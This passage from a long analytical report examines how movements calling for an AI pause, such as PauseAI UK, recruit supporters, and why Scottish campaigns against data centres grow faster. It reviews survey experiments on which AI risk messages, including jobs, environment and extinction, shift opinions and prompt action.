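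Social media reaches more people and requires less of them. A clip of a Pull the Plug activist shouting from a chair at an AI conference drew 153,000 likes on Instagram, while the group had about 300 members. The likes could come from anywhere in the world, and from people who may have enjoyed the scene without wanting to join anything. Still, the example illustrates that hearing about a group is only the second step toward joining it, and that publicity can grow very fast without membership growing as fast.

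None of this settles where additional money should go. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI already has more newcomers than it can take in, but it could still be unknown to most of its sympathisers. A campaign that reached ten times as many people without more organisers to greet them would lose most of them at the third step instead.

### Whether the support is deep enough to mobilise

The British branch believes the support exists and needs organising. According to its review, the amount of evidence people need before they start to worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and more people reach their threshold as AI improves. The branch sees its job as getting as much as possible out of the concern that exists at any given time. It doesn't see persuading the public as the work it is best placed to do, partly because other organisations already spend heavily on it and partly because it expects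 concern to grow mainly through progress in AI.

One objection is that the support is too weak to organise. Many people tell pollsters that they would ban factory farming and then go on buying the meat, so a majority for a ban can coexist with a small movement for decades. Support for an AI pause may likewise be an answer that commits people to nothing, given to a question most of them had not considered before.

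A ban on factory farming would make meat more expensive, and a supporter's weekly shopping shows how willing she is to pay more. But an AI pause would leave today's systems running, so someone who supports it and uses a chatbot every day isn't being hypocritical. Her support may still be shallow, because she has never had to give anything up for it, and none of the polls described earlier included a question about whether she would.

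The last line of the table gives a better answer because it counts only the 2% who think that AI will probably kill everyone and say that they vote with AI in mind, which excludes nearly everyone whose support might be shallow. Using that 2% instead of the 51% who back a pause cuts the predicted London march from 1.5 million to 60,000. Shallow support could therefore explain a gap of about 25 times, but a further gap of about 60 times remains. The calculation applies an American figure to Britain and could be well out, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for shallow support to explain the whole gap.

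Oegema and Klandermans (1994) followed Dutch people through a petition against the same cruise missiles. Of those who first said they intended to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest still did not sign. About 70% therefore did as they had said. Weak commitment was one reason for both losses, which fits the objection. The other reason was social. People who changed their minds lacked support from those around them, and people who still intended to sign but didn't had little contact with anyone who had signed. Support can be shallow because nobody the supporter knows shares it, and an organiser can do something about that.

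A second reply is that active supporters will always be few, but that this doesn't matter much. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023) write in *Dynamics of Demand* that the people who take part in a movement are usually a small proportion of those who care about its issue. They say this isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, since a movement needs a large reservoir of sympathisers to draw on. The British branch describes two ways it could succeed, and only one needs mass participation. In the first, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or one British adult in 5,500, lobby on every AI question, with about 20 in each MP's constituency ready to ask for a meeting. The model is the American sugar industry, whose workers and suppliers once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. The second is a march of a million people in Westminster. A million is a little under 2% of British adults, which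 is within the range Klandermans gives for mass mobilisation. Starting from 1,000 and doubling every seven months, the branch would not reach a million until late 2032. It expects an AI disaster to bring most of the million, rather than steady growth.

MIRI's pledge drive for a march on Washington tests commitment more directly than a poll does, because signing is at least an action. Its target of 100,000 signatures is about 3% of the American voters who expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues. That is high for a movement of this size but modest by historical standards, since the Dutch peace movement got more than 5% of a far larger and less alarmed group to demonstrate.

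The promise binds only once the target is met. This addresses a problem that Klandermans describes, in which people who expect a small turnout stay home and so keep it small. But the condition also makes the count a weaker measure of commitment. While the total is low, signing shows little more commitment than answering a pollster, because the signer can be fairly sure that nobody will hold her to it. A signature means more as the total nears the target. Even then, if pledgers kept their word as often as the Dutch petitioners did, 100,000 pledges would bring about 70,000 people. The actual number would probably be lower, since a trip to Washington is harder than signing a form.

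### Who does the asking

Research on protest suggests that personal contacts are better than advertising at reaching sympathisers. In the Dutch march study, whether people intended to go was more closely linked to their friends, relatives and neighbours than to contact from a peace organisation. Such findings could simply reflect protesters making friends with other protesters, because most studies in the field measure friendships and activism at the same time and so can't show which came first.

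van Stekelenburg, Anikina and colleagues (2013), in *From Correlation to Causation*, got round part of the problem by luck. They surveyed people who had moved into a newly built Dutch neighbourhood within the previous month or so, and surveyed them again two months later. In between, the city gave a mosque permission to hold services in a community building, and residents protested against the decision. The researchers therefore knew how many people each resident was in touch with before there was anything to protest about. The size of that network proved to be of great importance for who took part. The study isn't an experiment, and sociable people may differ from solitary ones in other ways that matter. It does show that the network came first.

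*Micromobilization* describes how 34 women joined a movement. Eight got involved on their own initiative. Friends or acquaintances recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends three, and other relatives ten. Many of the women said they joined because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them that change came after they had met people in the movement.

The evidence so far on why members joined the Pause movement consists mostly of press interviews. The marchers who spoke to reporters in November talked about extinction and loss of control, and those at the Pull the Plug march two weeks later talked about jobs, farmland and corporate power. A questionnaire would probably collect similar answers. If the women's accounts are typical, it would not show who first brought each member along, which is what an organiser most needs to know.

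This evidence suggests that PauseAI UK recruits people who are harder to bring in, since a large fraction of its members had never taken part in grassroots advocacy before. The branch sees this as a strength because newcomers interest journalists and look like the unpolitical majority. But they lack the contacts that usually bring people into movements. Of the volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi, 90% had already been active in a movement or a civic organisation, a higher share than among those who signed up and didn't go. That campaign was dangerous, and past activism seems to matter most for risky work, so the comparison with a permitted march through King's Cross is loose.

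Klandermans distinguishes two ways for a movement to reach potential supporters. It can work through existing organisations, such as churches, unions and parties, whose members probably sympathise and already read what the organisation sends them. Or it can build its own network, which takes more effort but is more reliable once it exists. The textbook's best example of the first is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955. Earlier civil rights organisations had struggled to bring out large numbers, and the boycott succeeded because local clergy led it and used the churches to mobilise people. PauseAI UK is mostly building its own network. It starts a local group when a city has enough keen volunteers, gives the group a standard talk to deliver repeatedly, and has it arrange transport to protests, which helps with the fourth step. It holds social events to keep people involved. It has found that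 people sign up for a conference more readily than for a demonstration, so it runs the two close together and invites the conference audience to the march.

Existing networks may explain why PauseAI has recruited more people in London. The London branch says the city has more PauseAI members and larger AI protests than any other in the world. London also has hundreds of AI safety researchers and dozens of related organisations, and a network of people worried about AI existed there before the branch did. In February the group also drew on another network by marching with Pull the Plug, some of whose activists had come from climate groups.

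### Why campaigns against data centres recruit faster

Campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, have grown much faster, most clearly in Scotland. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that used to campaign mostly for green belt land, grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000. In East Ayrshire, people near the village of Hurlford started a group against a 530-megawatt data centre planned for about 150 hectares of farmland. It had some 800 members "within weeks", one of its campaigners says in LBC's *Ministers must ‘get a grip’ on data centre applications, campaigners say*. That is more than twice Pull the Plug's membership in all of Britain.

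On 14 November, a week before PauseAI UK's march, thousands of people walked down Edinburgh's Royal Mile against the data centres, according to LBC's *Thousands march through Edinburgh in protest against AI centres*. If "thousands" meant only 2,000, all living in Scotland, then about one in 2,250 of Scotland's roughly 4.5 million adults marched. The London march drew one British adult in 55,000. These figures count different things, including names on a charity's list, a village group's own count of its members, and a journalist's impression of a crowd, but the difference is too wide for that to explain it.

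The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions found roughly as many sympathisers for one cause as for the other, at least in the United States, so the difference in participation must arise later, between sympathising and joining.

A planned data centre gives organisers an obvious group to recruit, because everyone who lives near the site has a reason to care and a neighbour to tell. The rural charity made this easier with an online map of planned sites that links to the planning documents and local campaign for each one. It also ran events, in person and online, to put interested people in touch with others in their area. The organisers of the Edinburgh march could call on more than 80 groups. Daily Business' *Data Centre opponents gather to demand action* (2026) lists Friends of the Earth Scotland and several local campaigns among those behind the march, and Savage Minds' *Scotland’s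 Data Centre Boom* adds trade unionists, anti-war campaigners and a health network. Each group could invite members who already trusted it. In February, PauseAI UK had only one sizeable partner, which was about two months old.

People also want to take part more readily in a local campaign. Klandermans uses almost the same example, in which people hear that a waste incinerator is planned next to their neighbourhood and living there quickly becomes a shared identity that they act on. "We're parents, neighbours and ordinary people," a West Edinburgh campaigner told Daily Business. Supporters of an AI pause have no such place in common. The local campaigners can also see results. Scottish ministers have paused approvals until new planning guidance is ready and have told councils to notify them of large applications. The industry's complaints that Scotland will lose investment are also a sign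 that the campaign is having some effect. Newcomers to the pause movement see much less progress, because governments have not yet begun negotiating the treaty it wants.

People who will never march can still do useful work for the campaign. Kat Jones, who directs the rural charity, fondly calls it "a campaign of nerds", whose supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and send freedom of information requests. The fourth step is also easier when the meeting is in the village hall.

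AI's need for buildings has given protesters a "very physical, concrete object of protest", Fournes says in the report that Formosa Deportiva republished. But people who protest against the buildings may not go on to support a halt in AI training. The Edinburgh coalition wants a pause on building, proper impact studies and a say for local people, citing energy bills, water, health and the climate. If it won all of that, many of its marchers could be content for AI training to continue elsewhere.

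Research on activists' later lives gives some reason to doubt that local campaigners will go on to join the pause movement. When McAdam and Paulsen re-examined the Freedom Summer volunteers, they found that earlier membership of movement organisations led to further activism only among people who saw themselves as a particular kind of activist and whose friends sustained that identity. If the same holds here, a villager who joins a campaign to save a field, and stops once the council refuses permission to build on it, is unlikely to turn up at a march about superintelligence.

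## Whether messages change opinions about AI

Nearly all the research on messages about AI tests whether they change people's opinions. Researchers give people a text to read, ask for their opinions, and compare the answers with those of people who read nothing. These experiments can measure the effect of a headline or leaflet on opinion fairly precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether readers go on to join a group or campaign.

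### How a survey experiment works

People who take a PauseAI flyer are probably more worried about AI than people who walk past, but they may have taken it because they were already worried. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show whether the flyer changed anyone's opinion. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who reads the message. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including their earlier opinions, so any difference in their answers that is too big to be chance must come from the message.

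The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three online experiments on 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023. It randomly assigned each person either to read a short message about bias in AI, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or to a control group that read nothing. Everyone answered the same questions, in an order that varied from person to person. The researchers checked that the groups had the same mix of people and discarded the answers of anyone who rushed. They measured each message's effect as the difference between its group's average answers and the control group's.

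A message that changes people's survey answers doesn't necessarily recruit them. Respondents answer minutes after reading a text that they might have ignored on the street, and their answers commit them to nothing. Agreement is also only the first of the four steps to attending a demonstration. The messages that change what people think may not even be the ones that change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people, sometimes to change an attitude and sometimes to act, for example by signing a petition or giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizable effects on what people did, but there was no evidence that these effects were correlated with the effects on attitudes. A conversation with a chatbot is very different from a leaflet,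 but if the result carries over, the leaflet with the best survey scores may not be the one that recruits the most people.

### Warnings raise worry about what they describe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a message close to the Pause movement's. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 on 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Participants outside the control group each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the tone was the same across the three sets.

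Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases were small, and people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing, as critics often object. They found no consistent sign that it does. Their second experiment gave the objection some support, since people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to pass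 the usual statistical test by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point difference just missed the threshold.

A campaign can therefore warn about extinction without making its readers care less about bias or lost jobs. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this does not show whether the warnings distract institutions, for example by changing what funders pay for or regulators focus on.

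Longer texts seem to change opinions more. In May 2024, researchers showed 829 American adults a mock news article about the benefits of AI and 877 one about its risks, including lost jobs, surveillance and children who never learn to write. Each article was about 400 words long. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and the quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and it lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points. The article about benefits moved opinion the other way, but by half as much or less. Because each article combined several topics, the experiment can't show which of them changed people's opinions.

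A few years earlier, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested single-sentence messages in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Their warning, the closest any of these experiments came to testing a slogan, said that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it and 58% among those who read nothing. The two experiments differ in more than message length, since ChatGPT was released between them, but the single sentence clearly had very little effect.

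The largest change in belief came from a text about energy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans, some of whom read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment slightly above zero, while those who read the text rated it about 29 points lower, a clearly unfavourable view. They were also about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and said they would use chatbots less.

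### Support for policy moves less

People who become more worried about AI don't necessarily want the government to do more. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the energy text shifted readers' beliefs by 29 points, but it shifted their views on stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only 5 points on the same kind of scale. The May 2024 article about risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points out of seven, compared with 0.80 for beliefs. It also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before they release more AI applications. That statement is probably the closest to the case for a pause in any of these experiments. The reported results don't include support for an AI pause itself.

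For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants in March 2024 that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three versions made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, but support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining didn't change. Earlier dates didn't cause more worry than later ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, only the 2060 date had a significant effect on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable. The difference between the dates could also be due to chance, as each group had only about 600 people and the effects were small.

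Telling people that unemployment from AI was near did not make them want more done about it. This matters to the pause movement because its main argument is urgency, though nobody has run the same test for extinction risk.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change in policy views and came closest to measuring action. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician who expected AI and automation to destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or one that mixed the two views, and 3,304 read none. Of that last group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed one by 4, while the optimistic one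 lowered it by 2.6.

Readers of the pessimistic statement wanted action but were hardly clearer about what kind. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies slightly and by similar amounts.

Participants could then pick one of three real Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the three statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change that share, and the other two lowered it by about 3 percentage points. The pessimistic statement did raise concern about job losses, but mostly among people who had previously been optimistic, who are unlikely recruits.

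People over 65 were an exception. The share of them willing to sign the pessimistic petition rose by nearly 8 points after they read the pessimistic statement. Battiston and colleagues compared many subgroups, some of which will differ by chance, but this effect is about four times its standard error, so it is worth testing again.

The experiments use different scales. One rough way to compare them is to express each effect as a share of its scale's full range.

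| Message | Effect on beliefs or worries | Effect on support for government action |
|---|---|---|
| Five headlines about existential risk (Hoes and Gilardi) | 6–7% | Not in the article |
| News article about AI's risks, May 2024 | 13% | 3–4% |
| Text about AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | 15% | 3% |
| Politician's warning about jobs (Battiston and colleagues) | 12% | 7% |

The first figure for Battiston and colleagues is the rise in the share of people who mentioned job losses when they gave reasons for or against intervening. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined a separate question, which dangers work best in messages, with 1,063 participants.

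Policy views probably move less because they depend on more than one belief. A reader can accept that AI uses as much electricity as Ireland and still distrust regulators, or think that the companies will solve the problem. A message may move policy views more when it describes what the policy would support. Brodeur and colleagues' optimistic text explained how AI could save energy in buildings, and it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, three times the effect of the energy warning on support for regulation. A campaign for a pause might likewise gain more support by explaining how a pause would prevent the harm than by only describing the harm.

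### How this compares with political persuasion in general

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, a real campaign contacts some voters and leaves similar ones alone. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people choose is zero.

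Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe one exception in a plain-language summary. The canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, visiting those voters won it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than visiting voters chosen by polls, experience and intuition.

All the effects on AI opinion look large next to the average effect of zero on votes in general elections. But people vote weeks or months after a doorstep conversation, while survey experiments measure opinion minutes after people read a message. Voters in a general election can also rely on party loyalty, which they can't yet do on AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation hardly feature in the main parties' election programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts in any of the three countries they studied.

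Other survey experiments are a fairer comparison. *Why depolarization is hard* (2025) covers 77 treatments researchers had tried for reducing Americans' hostility to the other party. The average treatment moved people 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, or about 5% of the scale. Messages about AI change support for government action by a similar amount, 3% to 7%, and usually change beliefs more.

The effects found for AI messages look weaker than those in communication research as a whole. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, cites a review of 149 meta-analyses with an average effect of r = 0.21, and another of advertising with r = 0.19. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.21 means their averages differ by about 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Battiston and colleagues' 6.7-point effect on support for intervention is about 0.14 standard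 deviations, a third as much. The benchmark is probably too high, because researchers publish strong results more readily than weak ones and many of the studies in the review did not measure attitudes.

A single message about AI therefore changes beliefs somewhat more than a typical political message does, and changes policy views about as much or a little less.

How long the change lasts matters at least as much to a campaign. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* begins with the common criticism that survey experiments find real but short-lived effects. The treatments against party hostility wore off within two weeks. Experiments with partisan media have found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. Most of the effect of advertising in the 2000 presidential campaign also faded quickly, though some lasted at least six weeks.

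Of these researchers, only Battiston and colleagues checked whether the effect of a message about AI lasts. About two months after the experiment, they surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference in policy views between those who had read different statements. With around 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected an effect that was still at full strength but could have missed one that had halved. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and either could have hidden the effect of reading a paragraph about robots.

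If a message's effect typically lasts two weeks, a leaflet that changed minds on 1 November 2026 would have lost most of its effect by the London march on 21 November. To benefit, the group handing it out would need to collect readers' email addresses or promises to attend while they are still persuaded.

### Why an unfamiliar issue might be easier to move

One more article about immigration adds little for people who have heard the arguments for twenty years, but many people have barely thought about AI and may have nothing to weigh against the first article they read. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, only 24% knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, and 29% gave answers that amounted to "don't know" when asked for a short opinion on how automation and AI are affecting jobs.

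*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation, although neither of its two experiments was about AI policy. One was about science funding and had 1,007 participants, and the other was about satellite security and had 894. In each, about a third of the participants described their own circumstances and then wrote a short story about how an event would affect their lives, while an AI system suggested phrases. The event was a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts in funding for medical training in the first experiment, and a cyberattack on satellites in the second. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with people who used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second comparison is a stricter test than a control group that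 does nothing, because it rules out the possibility that simply writing with the tool changed people's answers.

Writing the story made both dangers feel closer to people's own lives than reading the expert's version did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for policy rose by only 0.16 for science funding but by 0.54 for satellite security, on which few people have a settled opinion. In the science funding experiment, participants who knew little about the subject moved by 0.32, and those who knew more hardly moved at all.

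The gap between the two subjects may have other causes. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect on attitudes to satellites because the subject is less polarising, and they measured attitudes with seven fine-grained questions in that experiment but only two in the first. Still, the difference between people who knew more and people who knew less appeared in both experiments.

An event about AI itself produced a similar pattern. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a talk at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment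 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The event had no control group, and one of the researchers had given the talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimate was ten times the median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and people who had just changed their minds may well have felt that they had known little. Newcomers are probably easier to persuade, but 15 of them are too few to show it.

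If messages change opinions about AI because people are unfamiliar with it, the effects should shrink as people learn more. Hoes and Gilardi, Menon and Zhang, and Battiston and colleagues all did their main fieldwork in 2024. The same headlines might well have less effect after the surge of attention to AI in autumn 2026.

AI companies can also use the public's unfamiliarity with the subject. Brodeur and colleagues' optimistic text improved people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about 20 points. In the experiments here, warnings changed beliefs more than good news did, and the May 2024 article about AI's benefits didn't reduce support for regulation. That favours the campaigners, but the companies have far larger advertising budgets.

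### Repetition, messengers, opponents and real behaviour

Participants in each of these experiments read the material once, whereas a campaign hopes to reach the same person many times. Repetition might stop an effect from fading or might bore people. Brodeur and colleagues name repeated exposure and durability as questions for future research, and none of the experiments on AI opinion answers them.

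The experiments also provide little evidence about trusted messengers. Brodeur and colleagues attributed the same text to a scientist for some readers and to a news article for others, and it made almost no difference, but both sources were strangers to the readers. The recruitment research described earlier suggests that the people who matter are friends, relatives and neighbours, and none of these experiments compared a message from a friend with the same message from an organisation. Battiston and colleagues used a fictional politician to keep any real leader's reputation from affecting the results. A campaign with a well-known spokesperson, popular or not, would get a different result.

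Outside a survey, someone who reads a leaflet about an AI pause will soon hear that a pause would hand the lead to China or delay new medicines. The best available evidence on how people respond to hearing both sides comes from Battiston and colleagues' mixed statement, which gave both hopes and fears about AI. It raised support for intervention by 4 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement, but cut willingness to sign any petition by 3.5 points. Real opponents make their case separately, and usually later, and none of these studies tested that.

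Even Battiston and colleagues couldn't connect their messages to real behaviour. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on the website. The petition link came at the end of the survey, after more questions, which must have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers couldn't trace signatures back to the statements, so they don't know whether the warning about jobs produced more signatures. Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition among their measures, but their article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits.

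A group could run the missing test cheaply by delivering one leaflet to some randomly chosen postcodes, a different one to others and nothing to the rest, then counting the sign-ups from each set of postcodes. Pull the Plug's form already asks for a postcode. The test would need a lot of leaflets. If one household in a thousand signed up, 20,000 copies of each version would bring in about 20 people per version, too few to tell a good leaflet from a slightly better one.

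## Which dangers move people to act

Most experiments on opinion have tested one kind of warning at a time and measured worry instead of action, so they give campaigners little help in choosing which danger to emphasize. Since autumn 2025, two teams have compared several dangers and asked which would get people to act. Jobs came first in the American test and the environment in the British one. Extinction, the Pause movement's main concern, came last in both.

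### What Americans chose

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were about the same length but took different approaches, such as stating a risk, telling a story or pointing to how many people agree. They weighted the answers by sex, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

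The survey used best-worst scaling, also known as maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. That made 60 showings per respondent and 63,780 across the sample, or about 3,540 per message.

A message's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it was shown. A message shown 3,540 times and picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. Scores range from 1, for a message people always picked as best, to −1, for one they always picked as worst. A message can score zero either because everyone is indifferent to it or because half the respondents love it and half can't stand it.

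Researchers like this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly. It also stops generous raters from counting for more than harsh ones.

| Theme | How it did | Who responded to it most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores across its three messages | The same older parents, and women |
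| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst, mainly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest score | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

A theme's score can depend heavily on a single sentence. One of the three mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," and without it the theme's average rises to zero. The three extinction messages may also have included an unusually weak one, or all three may have been weaker than they needed to be. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than the approach, but three sentences are a small sample of the possible messages about extinction.

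Their abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their breakdown it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth among the youngest adults. That last ranking is uncertain because the group probably had little more than a hundred people in it, but the group matters because students and people in their early twenties are a natural source of volunteers.

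The larger limitation is that the test did not measure action. It was meant to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only picked the ones they found compelling. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and in Battiston and colleagues' experiment only a small fraction of those who said they would sign a petition did so.

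### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a trial it ran in March 2026. Its proposal on the funding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a survey experiment that compares texts about different harms. The lab planned to ask people what they intended to do and to record whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

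The trial had 3,467 British participants, and the lab registered its plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. The lab says in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that it tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by a superintelligence. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, even though people mention them most when unprompted, and extinction came last.

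*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the lab's index scores as 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harms to relationships and 14 for extinction. Since the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scaled the other scores against its strongest argument. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. It shows that extinction ranked far behind the environment, but not how many people either argument moved.

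More than a quarter of participants in the British study signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where the petition was harder to reach. The British figure covers all participants, whichever harm they read about, so we can't tell from it which argument produced the most signatures.

If the lab divided its participants evenly among 11 arguments, about 300 people read each one. Two groups of that size, each with a true signing rate of 25%, could differ by seven percentage points by chance. The difference between the highest- and lowest-ranked arguments on the index is probably real, but the exact order of those in the middle may not be.

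The lab names three conditions that help concern turn into action:

- **Anger.** The essay calls it the only emotion that predicted action at all. The lab's own summary is a little more cautious, and says that anger had the strongest association with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.
- **Closeness in time.** People were readier to act on harm that is arriving now than on harm that may come later.
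- **Concern for others.** This was strongest for people whom the reader feels responsible for.

The finding on anger is the easiest to misuse, because the lab randomly assigned the texts but not the anger. People who were already inclined to protest may also be the ones who get angry, so making a calm reader angrier might not make her act. Research on real petitions also found that those posted with moral outrage spread more widely but didn't gather more signatures, according to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*.

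A warning about extinction could meet all three conditions by naming the companies responsible, giving a date within a few years and mentioning the reader's own children. It is unclear whether such a message would do much better than 14.

### Why jobs come first in America and in the middle in Britain

In a May survey reported by Euronews (2026), seven in ten Britons said they were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, and more than half expected widespread unemployment. King's College London, whose Policy Institute worked on the survey, describes strong support for action in *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. For example, 53% backed a tax on companies to pay for retraining.

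The results differ partly because the two studies tested different messages. The American test had none about the environment, surveillance or biased algorithms, so those topics couldn't outperform jobs there. The British trial didn't cover children and AI companions, the runner-up in the American test. Only jobs and extinction clearly appear in both studies, and jobs beat extinction by a wide margin in each.

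The rest probably comes from the difference between finding a message compelling and acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way would pick a message about jobs as the most compelling of four in a survey, then respond by retraining. A new data centre, by contrast, leads to a planning meeting where they can object.

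The two methods also measure different things. Best-worst scaling measures how much a danger matters to people, however long it has mattered to them. A randomised trial measures only what an argument adds to the opinions people already have. Most Britons already worry about jobs, including those who then read about something else, so another paragraph on unemployment may add little. They probably knew less about the environmental effects, and Brodeur and colleagues' short text about electricity use had changed American readers' beliefs a good deal.

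This explanation doesn't account for the extinction argument coming last. Most people have given extinction little thought, so by the same reasoning an argument about it should have had a lot to add.

The economy may also have played a part. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs in the United States made losing a job feel close and personal. Social Change Lab's proposal included an American sample, and testing the same 11 arguments there would show how much of the difference is due to country.

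### Three psychological barriers

Before they ran their test, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three features of human psychology weaken extinction messages.

Terror management theory, a body of research in psychology, holds that people avoid thinking about death. Reminders of it make them anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their existing beliefs. If this is right, a slogan saying that everyone will die may catch readers' attention and then prompt them to dismiss it.

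**People underestimate exponential growth.** A quantity that keeps doubling looks small until quite late, and in experiments even educated people who know about the bias underestimate how large it will get. The argument for urgency about AI often depends on AI systems helping to build better ones, which would then build even better ones. A reader who pictures steady progress will find the predicted dates absurd.

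**People engage with what affects their own lives.** Psychologists call this the self-reference effect, and they originally found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Anyone can imagine losing a job or a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films have made it look like fiction.

They tested none of the three barriers, and they state in their limitations section that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects operate in the case of AI. The message test compared themes, and extinction could have come last because of any one of the barriers or because respondents thought it was unlikely. To test the first barrier, for example, researchers would have to vary how prominently a message mentions death while keeping the danger the same.

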